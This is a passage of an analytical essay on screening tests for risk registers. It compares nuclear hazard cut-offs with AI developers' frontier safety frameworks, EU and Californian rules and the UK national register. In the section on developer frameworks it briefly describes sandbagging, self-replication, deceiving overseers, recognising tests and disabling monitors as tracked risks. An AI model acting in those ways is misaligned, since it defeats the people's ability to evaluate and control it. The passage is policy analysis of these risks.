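| ENSI-A05, a Swiss guideline | Core or fuel damage | 1 in 1 billion |

The Swiss cut-off for core damage is a thousand times stricter than the American one. Neither is obviously a mistake, but many of the documents give no reason for their number. Germany mostly doesn't use screening criteria. Instead, its rules specify how a plant must deal with each hazard, and for aircraft, the specified hazard is the crash of a Phantom fighter jet.

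The US cut-off also depends on how safe the reactor is. Fiely and colleagues infer that one in a million was a sensible choice because it is 1% of one in 10,000, the highest total core damage frequency at which a plant can still apply for certain changes to its rules. Newer reactors are much safer, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expects their operators to lower the cut-off to match. A reactor with a core damage frequency of about one in a million from internal faults would need a cut-off of one in 100 million.

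Solar storms show how the newer, lower cut-off affects a bounding analysis. A solar storm can damage the electricity grid and leave a plant without outside power. Fiely and colleagues put the frequency of a storm stronger than the one in March 1989 at 0.0196 per year, and the chance that the resulting power loss damages the core of a new reactor at one in a million or less. Multiplying the two gives a core damage frequency of at most about two in 100 million per year, which is 50 times below the older cut-off but twice the newer one. Under the newer cut-off, the team must therefore study in more detail a hazard that it could otherwise have dropped in a few lines.

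Fiely and colleagues work for Westinghouse, which sells new reactors and would benefit from cheaper screening. Their complaint is fair, since the extra work may not lead to any change to the plant. But with a cut-off tied to the total, an operator can see which hazards make up the remaining risk. A fixed cut-off of one in a million would let the operator ignore a hazard as large as all the others combined.

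### Screening at a nuclear waste repository

A nuclear waste repository has to hold waste for far longer than a reactor runs. Its assessors screen "features, events and processes", such as a fault in the rock, an earthquake or the slow corrosion of a container. The US rules for Yucca Mountain, a proposed repository in Nevada, give three grounds for leaving one out.

The first test is low probability. NRC's *Limits on performance assessments* (2010) forbids the Department of Energy, which would build the repository, from considering anything the department estimates has less than a 1 in 100 million chance of occurring per year. The wording is stricter than in the reactor tests, which only allow a team to stop analysing a hazard.

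An item above that cut-off can still be left out if omitting it would not significantly change the results. This low-consequence test can exclude even an event that is certain to happen. For example, if one kind of corrosion will definitely attack a container but another kind will destroy it a thousand years earlier, the slower kind adds almost nothing to anyone's radiation dose.

The last ground for leaving out a hazard is regulation. The rules tell the department to assume that society, human biology and technology stay as they were when it applied for a licence. This is unlikely to hold over 10,000 years, but the rules presumably require it because nobody can forecast those changes and hearings could debate them endlessly. It would be a bad assumption for an AI register, because changes in technology are much of what the register covers. The low-consequence test is better suited to AI.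 For example, a hospital could leave out another route to a break-in if adding it wouldn't change the risk's owner, score or planned controls.

The length of time also matters, because a tiny yearly probability can add up to a much larger one over a long period. An earlier wording of NRC's *Limits on performance assessments* set the cut-off at one chance in 10,000 over 10,000 years, which averages one in 100 million per year. Over a million years, an event at that rate has about a 1% chance of happening.

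According to the text on FindLaw, the rules also require the department to give a technical basis for including or excluding each specific item, so it can't leave one out without explanation.

### The tests applied to a hospital break-in

We can apply the nuclear screening tests to the first hospital risk described earlier, in which criminals use a general-purpose model to break into the hospital's network.

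The hospital can apply the test for lesser damage to outcomes it has prepared for, but not to its defences. If it has rehearsed working without its network for three days, and the AI-assisted attack could do nothing worse, the test would seem to allow the hospital to drop the attack. An attacker who quietly altered patients' records, however, would do damage that the rehearsal did not cover. The test doesn't suit defences because, although a wall that withstands 3 pounds per square inch withstands every weaker blast, whatever exploded, a network that survived one attack may fail against a less sophisticated one that arrives by another route.

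The frequency comparison hardly works for AI risks. To leave out AI-assisted break-ins, the hospital would have to show that they are much rarer than ordinary ones and no worse. Intruders seldom reveal which tools they used, and the comparison could change within months when a more capable model comes out.

Distance does not protect a network, because an attacker can reach it from another continent. The nearest equivalent is a lack of exposure. A remote attacker cannot reach a scanner that has no network connection, as long as someone has checked the cables as well as the network diagram. This exclusion is less permanent than ruling out a volcano because it is far from a reactor, since a contractor can undo it in a minute by plugging in a laptop.

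Checking whether another entry already covers the hazard is the test that transfers best to AI risks, since a hospital can list AI-assisted cyberattacks under its existing entry for cyberattacks. But if that entry's owner has planned for one attack a year and AI models make ten possible, the plan will be inadequate even though the register lists the risk.

The break-in fails the test for slow hazards because an intruder could finish overnight. Being slow is not enough to pass, because the Canadian rules compare the time available with the time people need to act. Over five years, for example, theatre staff might lose the ability to schedule operations by hand. The hospital may notice only when the software fails, and retraining the staff could take months.

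A numerical test would need the yearly frequency of such break-ins and the chance that one causes severe disruption, and the hospital knows neither. It can sometimes do without these figures by working out the most harm a hazard could cause, as it could for the payment agent from the earlier example. Suppose the bank itself refuses any payment above £2,000 and any more than ten payments a day, and a clerk checks the account every evening. A thief with complete control of the agent could take at most £20,000 before the clerk saw it. If the hospital lists only financial risks above £100,000, it can leave this theft out without estimating its probability.

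The bank has to enforce the limits, because a thief who controls the agent could make it ignore its own instructions. The calculation covers only money, so if the agent can read patients' letters, the hospital needs a separate bound on the harm from a leak. The hospital has no comparable limit on the harm from the network break-in.

### What the tests take for granted

The nuclear tests work as well as they do partly because each concerns a particular plant in a particular place. Bohn and Lambright call for at least four visits to the plant. Ideally, seven specialists make the first visit, bringing tape measures and checking, for example, whether the battery racks are bolted to the floor. A later visitor checks whether the plant has changed since engineers wrote its safety report.

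A hospital could do something similar with its payment agent by listing every account, permission and connection. The developer of the underlying model can't inspect every customer's systems, which is close to Khlaaf's argument about operating envelopes. The supplier may also replace the model without the hospital changing anything. An exclusion based on what the old model could not do is then no longer justified.

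The tests also need usable frequency estimates. These are uncertain even for earthquakes, which have left records and geological traces. Two large research programmes, one for the NRC and one for the electricity industry, estimated how often the ground would shake at the Surry nuclear plant in Virginia. Bohn and Lambright report that the results differed significantly and that the NRC considered both equally credible. The frequency of AI misuse is even harder to estimate, because criminals respond to defences.

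When an estimate is uncertain, the choice between its mean and its median can decide whether a hazard is left out. Suppose an assessor gives a 90% chance that a hazard damages a reactor core once in 100 million years, and a 10% chance that it does so once in 10,000 years. The median estimate is one in 100 million per year, well below a cut-off of one in a million, but the mean is about one in 100,000, ten times the cut-off. The ASME/ANS standard specifies means, and some Finnish and German rules specify medians for the events a plant must withstand. Most of the guidance that the Nuclear Energy Agency reviewed doesn't specify either, so two assessors with identical beliefs could reach opposite decisions.

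Finally, a bounding analysis needs a credible upper bound. Physics sometimes supplies one. In theory, the temperature, pressure and water vapour of the air could set a maximum for rainfall, but the Nuclear Energy Agency found very little work that establishes such limits. The agency reports a record rate above 1,800 millimetres an hour over one minute, and nearer 400 for storms lasting close to an hour, but a record is only the worst event so far. At Fukushima in 2011, the combined hazards far exceeded what the owner and the regulator had expected.

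For AI, the most credible upper bounds on harm come from limits on what a system can access. A bank's payment limit, for example, caps how much an agent can pay out, however capable the agent becomes. Nobody has a similar figure for the most harm that millions of users could do with a general-purpose model, or for what a very persuasive model could talk people into. An assessor who writes down a "worst case" for these hazards is guessing, and should not treat the guess like a calculated figure such as the blast pressure from an exploding railway wagon.

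Fiely and colleagues suggest excluding one class of extreme event. A meteorite more than 1.5 kilometres across could cause a global catastrophe, and damage to one reactor would then add very little to the harm. This argument is sensible for a reactor assessment, but it fails for an AI register if the AI system could itself cause the catastrophe. The register would then leave out the worst risks because of their severity.

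### The case for ignoring very small probabilities

The numerical tests assume that some probabilities are small enough to ignore. Philosophers discuss this idea under the name *de minimis*, a Latin legal phrase about trifles. The case for it can take the following form:

1. Every decision has more remote possible outcomes than anyone could consider.
2. If every chance counted in proportion to the size of the harm, a far-fetched but enormous harm could outweigh everything else.
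3. Sensible people already ignore some chances, such as the chance that a meteorite will hit them on the way to the shops.
4. So there is a probability below which people may ignore a harm, however severe it is.

The first premise is true, but it supports only the weaker conclusion that people have a reason to stop thinking about a harm when the likely benefit of more thought no longer justifies the effort. Worse harms justify more thought, so the stopping point depends on the stakes, yet the argument's conclusion applies to harms of any size.

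The third premise has a simpler explanation. Staying at home to avoid meteorites is very inconvenient and prevents almost no harm, so even someone who considers every risk, however unlikely, would still go to the shops. People do take precautions against very unlikely harms when the precautions take little effort or money.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise. Suppose a man tells the hospital's board that its blue folders could start a chain of events that kills a vast number of people. The board gives this a probability of almost zero. He replies that the death toll would be larger than they thought, and he can keep raising it faster than the board lowers the probability. The board could dismiss his claim if it ignored all harms below a probability threshold. It could also dismiss the claim if it limited how much weight any harm can have in a decision, and it would not then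 have to ignore ordinary harms with small probabilities. The premise therefore shows that some part of the board's reasoning must change, but not that the board must ignore small probabilities.

The Nuclear Energy Agency suggests that an assessor could argue for leaving out any hazard rarer than once in ten million years. Plant assessments already leave out wars and pandemics, which recur every few decades or centuries, so including much rarer hazards would bias the results. But this shows only that the assessments are inconsistent. Assessors could fix that just as well by adding war, and a plant's operator can probably do more about a local flood than about a war.

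Small chances also add up. If someone ignores 1,000 independent risks that each have a 0.1% chance of happening this year, the chance that at least one happens is about 63%. The NRC cautions that a low probability does not mean an event will not occur. A threshold might still be an acceptable way to save effort, but its users have to know the total risk they are ignoring.

### How splitting makes a risk disappear

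A more basic objection is that whether a risk meets a threshold depends on how someone divides it. Suppose a hospital ignores any risk with less than a 1% chance of happening this year, and estimates a 4% chance that a failing AI system will close it for a week. The closure goes on the register.

Now suppose that the team splits the same risk into five scenarios, according to whether the first system to fail handles payments, theatre schedules, patient records, pharmacy orders or triage. Only one system can fail first, so the scenarios exclude one another and their chances add up to 4%. Each scenario has a chance of only 0.8%, which is below the threshold, so the team drops all five. If a closure would cost £10 million, the register now omits an expected loss of £400,000 a year, even though the risk to the hospital has not changed.

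Any risk can be split into scenarios that each fall below a probability threshold, because a team can always add detail. If the team specifies the month, a 0.8% scenario in which the pharmacy system fails first becomes twelve much less likely ones. A threshold for single scenarios therefore gives no definite result until someone decides how much detail a scenario should contain.

Fiely and colleagues' figures for meteorites show how dividing a hazard into parts can bring it below a cut-off. They divide meteorites into 17 size ranges and estimate how often each would devastate a given plant. They give a total of 6.15 in 100 million per year, although their rows add up to about 6.6. Either total is more than six times the cut-off of one in 100 million for a new reactor. Yet only one row, for meteorites between 25 and 50 metres across, exceeds the cut-off, at 3.1 in 100 million. Testing each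 row separately would eliminate the other 16, which have a combined frequency of about 3.5 in 100 million. If the remaining row were divided into four equal parts, each of those would fall below the cut-off too. Fiely and colleagues avoid this problem by adding the rows together before they apply the test.

### Ways to repair the threshold

The obvious remedy is to add together the scenarios in a group before applying the threshold. The hospital's five scenarios total 4%, so the group stays on the register. The team must not then apply the 1% threshold to each scenario, because that would remove all five.

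Deciding which risks belong in a group is difficult, because a manager can keep a trivial risk by grouping it with a large one, or leave out a large risk by dividing it among narrow groups. The earlier rule for sharing an entry helps, because the hospital can group risks by owner, controls and response before anyone estimates a probability.

Members of a group may still need different responses. Suppose that each of the five systems needs its own backup plan, and that each plan would halve the loss from its scenario. The 4% total justifies assessing closures as a group, but each plan covers only one scenario, which has a 0.8% chance. If the loss would be £10 million, each plan is worth up to £40,000 a year. The original threshold would have ruled out all five plans before anyone compared their costs with that figure.

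Another remedy is to let the team drop scenarios, starting with the least likely, only while the combined chance of everything it drops stays below 1%. It could then drop one of the five scenarios, at 0.8%, but not two. If someone split the same risk into 20 scenarios of 0.2%, the team could drop four, which again total 0.8%, so splitting the risk wouldn't let it leave out any more.

Nuclear cut-offs mostly apply to one hazard at a time, so they lack this protection. If each of the 68 hazards on the industry list contributed just under one in a million per year and a team dropped them all, it would ignore a total of nearly 68 in a million, about two-thirds of the one-in-10,000 figure from which Fiely and colleagues derive the cut-off. A total that high is unlikely in practice because most hazards are far below their cut-offs at any given plant. The Canadian standard also requires that screening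 not affect the assessment of risk, which would rule out dropping all 68 if assessors checked the total.

To apply a limit on the total risk from omitted hazards, the team needs at least a rough estimate for each one, which is work that screening is supposed to save. Pessimistic estimates for whole groups of hazards may be enough, but they require upper bounds that AI risk assessors often lack.

A team can also define the risk by the size of the harm and add up every route to it. Earthquake engineers do this when they estimate the yearly chance that the ground will shake harder than a given level, whichever fault is responsible. The hospital would estimate the chance of closing for a week or longer from any AI failure. Splitting the risk by cause then no longer affects the screening, and the team can separate the causes later when it assigns owners. The team must still fix the period, because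 a 4% chance over a year is about 0.3% over a month, and applying the 1% threshold every month would drop the closure every time.

Making the cut-off depend on severity avoids the assumption that a small enough chance does not matter "however severe" the harm. According to the Nuclear Energy Agency, guidance from the US Bureau of Reclamation, which manages dams, combines a yearly frequency of one in 10,000 with an expected loss of 0.001 lives per year. A dam failure that would kill 1,000 people reaches that expected loss at a frequency of one in a million per year. The bureau presents these figures as advice and leaves room for judgement about each site.

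An expected-loss threshold treats rare disasters better, but a team can still leave out a large risk by splitting it into smaller ones. If the hospital listed every risk with an expected loss above £100,000 a year, the closure would qualify at £400,000. If the team assessed the closure's five scenarios separately, at £80,000 each, it would again drop them all.

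## The inclusion tests used by AI developers and lawmakers

The companies that build the most capable AI models mostly choose risks by kind, because they have no measure like core damage frequency to screen with. They ask what the harm would be, how it could happen and what AI would add. Each company publishes the result in a safety framework, a policy that names the severe risks it watches for and describes how it handles them.

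Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tests each covered model for every risk on its list of "Tracked Categories", and it does not release a model that reaches a set level of capability until it has safeguards it considers sufficient. At a higher level, it needs safeguards even to continue development. Other teams may work on unlisted risks, but the framework does not make any release depend on them. These requirements are a good reason to set a high bar for listing, but they also give a company an incentive to keep the list short.

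### OpenAI's five tests and Meta's four

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates passes five tests. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the second version of the company's policy, has four. The two sets are very similar because OpenAI drew partly on the first version of Meta's policy, so they are not independent judgements.

| Test | OpenAI | Meta | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
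| Plausible | Someone can identify a causal pathway from frontier AI to the severe harm | The same, plus at least one scenario on that pathway that Meta can simulate | Fears with no stated route to harm |
| Measurable | OpenAI can build or adopt tests of abilities that closely track the potential for the harm | No separate test | Dangers that nobody can yet test for |
| Severe (Meta: catastrophic) | A plausible scenario would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | The effects would be large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible | Serious harm to smaller numbers |
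| Net new | Nobody could bring about the outcome as described with existing tools, such as those of 2021, and no frontier AI | The same, but without general-purpose AI and with no date | Harm that people can already do as widely and as cheaply |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Once the outcome occurs, people feel the harm at once, or it must follow because no feasible remedy exists | The same | Slow harm that people could still put right |

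None of these tests requires an estimate of how likely the outcome is. The companies therefore don't have to invent probabilities, but the word "plausible" excludes little, since a persistent assessor can find a pathway from almost any ability to almost any disaster. Meta's requirement that it be able to simulate the scenario is stricter, and it includes much of OpenAI's measurability test.

The hospital break-in from earlier sections shows how the severity test works. The pathway is easy to describe, and developers can test whether a model finds and exploits software flaws. But the harm from cancelled operations at one hospital falls far short of thousands of deaths, so the break-in fails the severity test. It might pass if criminals used the same model against a thousand hospitals in a week. The developer therefore lists the ability to attack at scale, and the hospital has to list the loss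 from a single attack on its own register.

The result of the net-new test depends on how someone describes the risk. Criminals were breaking into hospitals long before 2021, so "criminals break into a hospital" is not new. But both companies compare details of the outcome, including its scale, who carries it out and what it costs, so "a person with no training breaks into a hospital for £50" would count as new. Adding detail can therefore help a risk pass this test, even though it can put a risk below a probability threshold.

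OpenAI's mention of 2021 is important because it gives assessors a fixed baseline, which they need to see gradual changes add up. If each year's models make an attack 20% cheaper than the year before, no single model changes much compared with the previous year's tools, but after five years the attack costs about a third of its original price. Meta gets a similar result by leaving all general-purpose AI out of the comparison.

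Because a risk has to pass every test, each extra test makes omissions more likely, even when the test is sensible in itself. Suppose a risk meets all five tests, and assessors recognise each of these facts nine times in ten, independently of the others. The risk will then get onto the list only 59% of the time. With four tests, the figure is 66%. These figures are only illustrative, because real judgements are not independent.

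The developers' main defence is that they intend these lists for a few exceptional risks. Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, gives similar grounds for treating some risks specially: large-scale effects, a credible pathway to extreme harm, and impacts that could be instantaneous or irreversible. Concentrating on such harms makes sense if a developer has to act before release because it could do nothing afterwards.

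### Slow harm, and harm that nobody can measure

The slow erosion of public trust is a chronic risk. Over ten years, convincing fakes could become so common that people stop believing genuine election results, medical advice and emergency warnings.

The pathway from convincing fakes to public distrust is easy to describe, but Meta would struggle to simulate a decade of social change. A developer can measure how convincing a model's fakes are, but that would not closely track the harm, which also depends on newspapers, schools and politicians. Distrust has no obvious monetary cost or death toll, although thousands of people could die if a population ignored advice in a pandemic. Cheap, tailored propaganda on this scale may be new, even though propaganda itself is old.

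Because the last test contains an "or", slow harm still qualifies if it is irremediable. Nobody knows whether a country could restore trust after such a decade, so an assessor who must be certain that the harm is irremediable will probably leave the risk out. Meta acknowledges that some catastrophic harms may fail its tests because they unfold gradually or can be partly remedied, and says that other safety processes deal with these.

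A reasonable argument for the timing test is that when harm is slow and reversible, a developer can release a model, watch what happens and correct it. This works only if somebody is watching and the developer is able to make the correction. When fakes come from dozens of companies' models, each company sees only its own share, and withdrawing one model will not restore the trust that the fakes have damaged.

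A severe risk that nobody can measure gets different treatment at OpenAI. It can become a "Research Category", which means that the company will study the threat and try to develop tests for it. There are five of these:

- long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction
- sandbagging, in which a model performs differently on safety tests from how it would perform in real use
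- autonomous replication and adaptation, in which a model survives, copies itself and acquires resources
- undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving the people or systems that oversee it
- nuclear and radiological weapons

According to OpenAI, some of these areas need more research before anyone can measure them rigorously, while others cause no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards against tracked risks. Sandbagging is in the second group because it aggravates other risks. A model that hides its skill at making weapons is more dangerous than an equally skilled model that does not hide it.

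OpenAI's five Research Categories resemble a watch list, but the company mostly does not say what evidence would change a category's status. For autonomous replication, it lists conversion to a Tracked Category as a potential response without stating what finding would justify it. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, periodically reviews the research and judges whether the evidence is sufficient. Readers outside the company cannot tell how close any of the five is to becoming a Tracked Category.

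A measurability test can move a severe risk to a weaker list. In 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear weapons from its tracked list to its research list, the weaker of the two, although they could kill more people than almost anything else on either list. It cited physical barriers such as access to fissile material, which bear on plausibility. It also said that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, which limits what a private company can measure.

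Meta lists loss of control as a risk even though it cannot measure it directly. It defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer steer, change, confine or switch off an AI system that could do a great deal in the real world, and have no practical way to regain that power. Many of the harms that might follow are unforeseeable, so Meta does not try to list them. It looks instead for failures in its ability to evaluate a model before deployment and to monitor it in operation, because many of the pathways to harm would have to pass through these two controls. Developers can test for the skills that would defeat them, such as recognising a test or disabling a monitor.

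This method depends on Meta's assumption, stated in a footnote, that catastrophic harm would eventually follow if an AI system stopped performing as intended. The entry therefore passes the "catastrophic" test without Meta tracing a particular disaster. That is probably the right choice for this kind of risk, but Meta makes no similar assumption about trust. If it assumed that disaster would eventually follow once people stopped believing genuine warnings, the erosion of public trust would pass the same test.

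### What the developers list

OpenAI's list still dates from April 2025. In August 2026, the company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework because upcoming models call for a broader approach. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes an OpenAI assessment that still rates models on the same three tracked categories. The second version of Meta's framework adds loss of control to the weapons and cyber risks in the first. Google DeepMind (2025) revised its framework in September 2025 and added another set of capability levels in April 2026.

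| Risk | OpenAI's own list | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Tracked | Listed | Listed |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research only | Not listed | Listed |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Listed | Listed |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Tracked | Part of loss of control | Listed |
| Loss of control | Research only, in several parts | Listed | Listed, with an exploratory approach |
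| Manipulation | Not listed | Only as fraud, under cyberattacks | Listed |

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The new version's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems in positions to do serious damage, and the automation of research, but not persuasion. In the 2024 version, Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models could pose risks but considered the capability too poorly understood to make a commitment about it.

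The companies agree most about biological weapons and least about manipulation. Some of their differences are smaller than they appear from the headings, because Meta and OpenAI cover some forms of persuasion under other headings. Meta's cyberattack category includes scams that cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss, in which AI chooses victims, wins their trust and moves the money. OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy includes successful social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access or information.

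OpenAI says it tracks self-improvement because a rapid and hard-to-follow acceleration in AI abilities is plausible, net new and potentially irremediable. The danger is that new risks would appear faster than the company's oversight could deal with them, not that the acceleration itself would kill anyone. That seems a good reason to list self-improvement, but it also describes an aggravating factor, and OpenAI cites the lack of direct harm as a reason for keeping some other capabilities on its research list. The five tests leave a lot of room for judgement about which indirect pathways to harm count.

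A company can also change what it commits to do about a listed risk. The earlier version of Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* promised to stop developing a model at the critical threshold if Meta could not mitigate the risk. The current version permits continued development only if safeguards reduce the risk to a moderate level. The two promises may have the same effect in practice, but only the earlier one states plainly what Meta would do.

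### Persuasion as a test case

OpenAI tracked persuasion in the first version of its framework and removed it in April 2025. It said that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as technical standards and state laws on showing where content came from. For its own products, it would ban use for political campaigning and lobbying and investigate influence operations. OpenAI also said that persuasion risks do not fit its criteria. It did not say which of the five they fail, but it mentions its definition of severe harm in the same sentence, so it most likely meant severity.

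The need for a response from society is a weaker reason to exclude persuasion than it looks, because biological weapons need one too. OpenAI tracks the most dangerous biological capabilities even though its own table for them includes a commitment to contribute to pandemic preparedness. A better argument would be that testing a model before release reveals little about how people will use it to persuade. If so, persuasion doesn't belong on a list whose purpose is to trigger such tests.

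Five months later, Google DeepMind came to the opposite conclusion and added manipulation to the risks it covers. Its concern is that someone could misuse a highly manipulative model to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, causing harm on a severe scale. The company said that the addition built on its research into how generative AI manipulates people. It holds that a model's ability to manipulate could lead to severe harm, and treats that ability as something it can study before release. OpenAI appears to doubt that the harm meets its threshold, and prefers to look for misuse after release.

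An experiment could settle part of this disagreement. Researchers could have AI systems and professional fundraisers each ask strangers for donations, and test whether the AI systems raise more money per conversation.

That result would matter most for measurability. Anyone who left persuasion out because nobody could test it would have to explain why the experiment did not count. They could answer that OpenAI's test requires a measure that closely tracks the severe harm, and that success in raising donations may poorly predict success in swinging an election or provoking a riot.

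It would also support the claim that the risk is net new. A skilled fundraiser can hold only one conversation at a time. Persuasion is not new, but its scale and cost would be if a model could outperform the fundraiser in millions of conversations at once.

The experiment would provide much weaker evidence about severity, because persuading someone to give to charity is very different from causing thousands of deaths. It also would not show that the effects are irremediable, which would require evidence about how long they last and whether later arguments undo them. OpenAI could therefore accept the result and still leave persuasion off its list, but it could not reasonably justify doing so by claiming that AI is no better at persuasion than people are.

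Fraud is the easiest kind of persuasion to measure in money. If an AI system cheated each victim out of $5,000, it would need 40 million victims to do $200 billion of damage, roughly the minimum for OpenAI's severity test. Fraud on that scale is possible but would be extraordinary. With a $1 billion threshold, 200,000 victims would be enough. Much of the disagreement about persuasion may come from differences in the damage threshold each list uses.

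### The EU's four fixed risks and its search procedure

OpenAI's voluntary list does not include persuasion, but the company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet its legal obligations, covers it under harmful manipulation. The framework's other three categories are cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; and loss of control. All four match the categories in the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.

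The Code, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers models with "systemic risk", broadly those capable enough to do harm across the EU market. Signatories to that chapter must assess and manage the same four risks for each such model, even if a risk fails the company's own inclusion tests. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025.

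Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. They first list risks the model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They base this list on what they know about the model and similar ones, including past incidents, and on outside research and information from the EU's AI Office. They then consider the nature and sources of each risk, decide which risks are systemic, and develop scenarios of how each systemic risk could come about.

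To be systemic, a risk must be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread widely through the products built on a model. Speed and irreversibility count in favour of listing but are not required, which is the biggest difference from the companies' tests. The slow erosion of trust fits under "society as a whole", and its slowness would not exclude it. It might still fail the first condition, because if small, old models can produce most of the fakes, a signatory could argue that the risk is not specific to the most advanced ones.

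The open search seems to have added little to OpenAI's published list, which contains only the four risks the Code already requires. The published document is a summary, so OpenAI may have considered other risks without listing them there. A developer that both runs the search and decides which risks count as systemic can easily add none to the required four.

A developer may also do little work on a risk that it is required to list. OpenAI sets out three tiers of capability for each of the other risks but none for harmful manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and repeats that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. Its weapons category also gives little detail on nuclear threats, since the tiers for dangerous assistance describe only chemical and biological ones. Still, OpenAI has had to say publicly what it does about manipulation, which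 its voluntary framework does not require.

### California's definition of catastrophic risk

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. Its definition of catastrophic risk is narrower than the EU Code's definition of systemic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or the use of that model, will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage to or loss of property. The harm has to arise from a single incident, in which the model does at least one of the following:

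- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The law expressly excludes three kinds of risk. The first is risk from information that a model provides, if substantially the same information is publicly available from a source other than a foundation model. The second is risk from lawful activity by the federal government. The third is harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not contribute materially to the harm.

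The exclusion for public information is a form of net-new test. Under its wording, a developer cannot argue that its model adds nothing because a rival's model already gives the same answer. The exclusion for government activity, by contrast, limits what the state's law covers. It is no reason to think that the risk is small, because a lawful military use could kill just as many people.

Whether SB 53 covers the hospital break-in depends partly on who directed it. If a model broke into the network on its own and more than 50 patients died or were seriously injured, the risk of that incident could count. If a criminal directed the model at every step, the same harm would fall outside the cyberattack provision because the model had meaningful human oversight. A hospital should therefore not treat California's definition as a guide to which cyber risks matter to it.

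California's SB 53 has no separate heading for manipulation. An autonomous scam could count as theft, but 200,000 separate conversations with victims might not be a single incident, and the erosion of public trust certainly isn't one. SB 53's numerical threshold is much lower than OpenAI's, though. A model that released a pathogen's recipe and so contributed to 200 deaths could meet SB 53's definition while falling well short of the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's.

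### A fixed legal list or a developer's own tests

The strongest reason for a fixed list is that it takes the decision away from the organisation that has to act on it. At OpenAI, an internal group approves the account of each tracked threat and recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders make the final decision. Every extra category means more tests, more safeguards and possibly a later release. Even if the people involved are entirely sincere, they will rarely list a borderline risk when doing so could delay a product. OpenAI removed persuasion from its own list, but it had no power to remove harmful manipulation from the EU's.

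A fixed list also lets outsiders compare companies. If four developers must all report on cyberattacks, a regulator can see which has the weakest tests. When each developer chooses its own categories, the regulator first has to work out what each category covers, because one company may include romance scams under "cybersecurity" and another may not.

One argument against adding more risk categories to the law is that statutes change slowly. Meta could add loss of control by publishing a new version of its framework, but a legislature may need years to amend a statute, and developers will keep releasing more capable models in the meantime. Lawmakers also know less than developers about unreleased models when they choose categories. SB 53, for example, does not name AI that accelerates AI research, which OpenAI tracks. Finally, a company can satisfy a legal heading with a few vague paragraphs,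 so a longer list may add paperwork without improving safety.

These are good objections to having only a fixed list, but they do not give a developer a reason to remove anything from one. If regulators set a mandatory minimum and each company adds the risks its own tests identify, lists can still be updated almost as quickly, because companies need nobody's permission to add to them. Companies will waste some effort on risks that turn out to be minor, which a regulator can limit by reviewing the minimum at fixed intervals.

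The EU Code comes close to this arrangement. Its weakness is the open search, in which a signatory can reject a candidate risk without any outsider hearing about it. Regulators could ask signatories for the full list of candidates as well as the final one, with the failed test noted beside each rejected risk.

The companies' tests would work well for adding risks if measurability determined what a company does about a risk, rather than whether it lists the risk. A plausible and severe risk that nobody can measure needs research and perhaps extra caution. Meta's critical threshold already includes a rule of this kind, which can apply when a model introduces catastrophic risks whose likelihood or severity the company cannot bound with current methods. If a mandatory minimum had included manipulation, OpenAI could still have used its tests to add self-improvement in 2025, but not to drop persuasion.

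## Where national risk registers put AI

Laws such as SB 53 require companies to deal with certain AI risks. Governments also keep their own lists of risks, so that ministries, councils and hospitals know which emergencies to prepare for. The United Kingdom publishes its list and much of its method. Its government has named AI as a danger to the country since 2023, but treats it as a long-term problem that makes other emergencies worse rather than as an emergency in itself.

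### How a risk gets onto the British register

Officials find candidates for the National Risk Register, and for the classified assessment behind it, by consulting people in government departments, the devolved governments, the scientific community and outside bodies. Each risk then has a lead department, the one that deals with the subject day to day. According to *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026), the lead department estimates how likely and how harmful its risk is, and makes sure plans exist for it.

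Assigning each risk to a department gives somebody a reason to act on it, but it can also keep risks without a clear owner off the register. Flooding clearly belongs to the environment department. An AI agent that escaped its developer's control might disrupt hospitals, banks and power stations at the same time, and its closest match would be the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which runs none of them. Each risk a department proposes also adds to its work, which gives it a reason not to propose more. Developers have a similar reason to limit the risk categories they track.

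In 2024, the UK COVID-19 Inquiry recommended that the government stop relying on lead departments to prepare for emergencies that affect the whole country's systems, and put the Cabinet Office in charge instead. The Cabinet Office says it has strengthened its role in such emergencies, but lead departments still own the risks.

A second screen is whether a candidate adds anything to the list. Even a serious risk may not, if existing entries already lead people to prepare for its consequences. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, written for the 2023 edition, explains that officials do not try to capture every risk. They want a range of risks that represents the dangers facing the country, so that planners can prepare for consequences that many causes share. For example, a hospital needs water whether a burst main or an attacker has stopped the supply.

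The Cabinet Office has a more exact rule for variants of a listed risk. It adds another scenario if the impacts would differ substantially or planners would have to do something significantly different. Coastal, river and surface-water flooding have separate scenarios for this reason. The rule is close to the one suggested earlier for sharing an entry, and it is probably the fairest test for AI because the government already uses it for all other risks.

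### Choosing the worst plausible case

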